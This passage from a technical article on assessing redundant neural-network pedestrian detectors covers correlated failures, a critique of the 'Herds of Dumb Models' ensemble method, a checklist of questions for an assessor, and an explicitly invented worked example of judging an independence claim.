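A developer can answer that redundancy does not need to be perfect. Gottschalk and colleagues agree that it could help reduce test data moderately and work alongside other methods. They expect a reduction of at most a factor of ten, based on the lowest correlations in their experiments.

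The reply is a sound reason to install a second channel. If each detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and ρ is 0.24, both miss the same pedestrian in only about one case in 42,000. A car that misses a quarter as many people is clearly better, provided it does not brake falsely too often. But the developer can claim the fourfold gain only after measuring it on the pair of detectors that will go into the car.

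Other ways of reducing the test burden need the same scrutiny. For example, Gottschalk and colleagues mention using a strong network to label the test images. If that network was trained on the same recordings as the two channels, all three may miss the same pedestrian, and the test would count the channels' miss as a correct answer.

### Many models trained on random subsets

In *Herds of Dumb Models*, presented at the computer safety conference SAFECOMP 2024, Mc Guire, Allende and Hernández propose using far more networks. They train many small networks with randomly chosen designs, each on a random 20% of the training data. Groups of these networks, called herds, classify slightly altered copies of an image. The system answers only if all the herds agree, and otherwise reports the result as unknown so that the machine can move to a safe state.

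The idea comes from Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If jurors vote independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict. The theorem depends on independence, which random samples from one dataset do not provide.

Mc Guire and colleagues tested eight herds of 16 networks on 300 CIFAR-10 images. Individual herds gave wrong answers for 1 to 8 images. All eight herds agreed on the right answer for 134 images and never agreed on a wrong one. Zero errors in 134 answers is still consistent with a true error rate as high as 2.2%, at 95% confidence. The system withheld an answer for more than half of the images. (Their table lists only 74 such images, but its column does not add up to 300.) Mc Guire and colleagues acknowledge that the method rejects too many inputs for practical use.

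A second test used 300 images from CIFAR-100, most of which belong to none of the ten classes the networks were trained to recognize. Each herd still assigned a class to between 38 and 47 of them, and all eight agreed on a class for 15. If each herd had classified images independently of the others, the expected number classified by all eight would be less than 0.0001. Mc Guire and colleagues judge most of the 15 classifications acceptable, because a CIFAR-100 vehicle can fit a CIFAR-10 class, but they count four as real errors.

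They attribute the herds' shared wrong answers to chance rather than common causes. They give no measurement of error correlation to support this, and the 15 agreements are strong evidence against it. Some unfamiliar images evidently look like the same known class to all the herds.

Random subsets also spread a labelling error across more herds than partitions would. If each network draws its 20% independently, a mislabelled image reaches about 26 of the 128 networks and has an 80% chance of reaching at least one in every herd. Giving each herd its own eighth of the data would confine the image to one herd, but each network could then train on at most 6,250 images, down from 10,000.

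Withholding an answer when networks disagree may still be useful. It catches errors that differ between networks, though not those they share. A car on a motorway also needs a safe way to respond when the networks withhold an answer, since stopping abruptly can be dangerous.

### Questions for an assessor

An assessor can use the following questions as IEC uses its hardware checklist, but without scoring the answers, because no published data would justify any weighting of them.

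1. What counts as a failure, and is the unit an image, an object, a kilometre or an hour?
2. Which faults should the split confine to one channel, and does its unit match them?
3. How did the team search for near-duplicates between the partitions and in the test set, and how many did it find?
4. Do the channels share pretrained weights, labelling rules, labelling software, sensors or a computer?
5. Which conditions of use are rare or absent in both partitions?
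6. Do the test images come from new places, and could their labels repeat the channels' mistakes?
7. On how many test inputs did both channels fail, only A, only B, and neither?
8. How wide is the confidence interval if the team resamples whole drives?
9. In which conditions do the coincident failures concentrate?
10. How does the pair compare with two channels that both trained on all the data?
11. How often does the combined system raise a false alarm?
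12. If the argument multiplies failure rates, what shows that ρ is about as small as p?
13. Which of these checks will the team repeat after it retrains a channel?

The seventh question is a good place to start, because a team without those four counts has not measured the dependence between its channels.

### A verdict on an invented claim

In an invented example, a developer claims that pedestrian detectors A and B fail independently because they were trained on separate halves of the company's recordings. Each detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000, so the developer expects only one in 100 million to be missed by both.

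The developer split the recordings by drive and used exact hashes to confirm that no file is in both halves. Both detectors started from the same pretrained weights, and one contractor labelled all the images. The recordings contain no snow, although the company will sell the car in Norway. In a test on 50,000 pedestrians from other drives, each detector missed five people, with no overlap. The developer therefore reports a ρ of zero.

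Five failures are too few to support that value. Even if B repeated 45% of A's failures, it would have a 5% chance of repeating none of these five. The test therefore does not rule out correlations close to those between networks trained on separate halves of small image datasets.

The absence of coincident failures supports a weaker claim. If the 50,000 pedestrians are independent, the rule of 3 puts the rate at which both detectors miss someone below 3/50,000, or one in about 16,700, at 95% confidence. This bound is 6,000 times the rate the developer claims. Showing a rate below one in 100 million by the same method would take 300 million pedestrians without a coincident failure.

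| Part of the claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No file is in both halves | Accept | The hashes show this |
| A fault confined to one drive reaches only one detector | Not yet | Another car may have filmed the same scene, and exact hashes would not find it |
| The detectors fail independently | Reject | Five failures each are too few, and the detectors share weights and labelling rules |
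| Both miss at most one pedestrian in 100 million | Reject | The figure depends on independence |
| Both miss at most one in 16,700 in the tested conditions | Accept provisionally | The developer still has to recalculate the bound by drive |
| The result applies to Norwegian winters | Reject | Neither the training data nor the test included snow |

If the developer then proposes a β of 5% from the IEC checklist, which would give one coincident miss in 200,000 pedestrians, the assessor should reject this as well, because the checklist scores the hardware. A larger test that includes pedestrians in snow and uses labels from a different contractor would help more. The developer should also retrain one detector from different pretrained weights, and should do so before that test because the counts for the present pair would not apply to the new pair.
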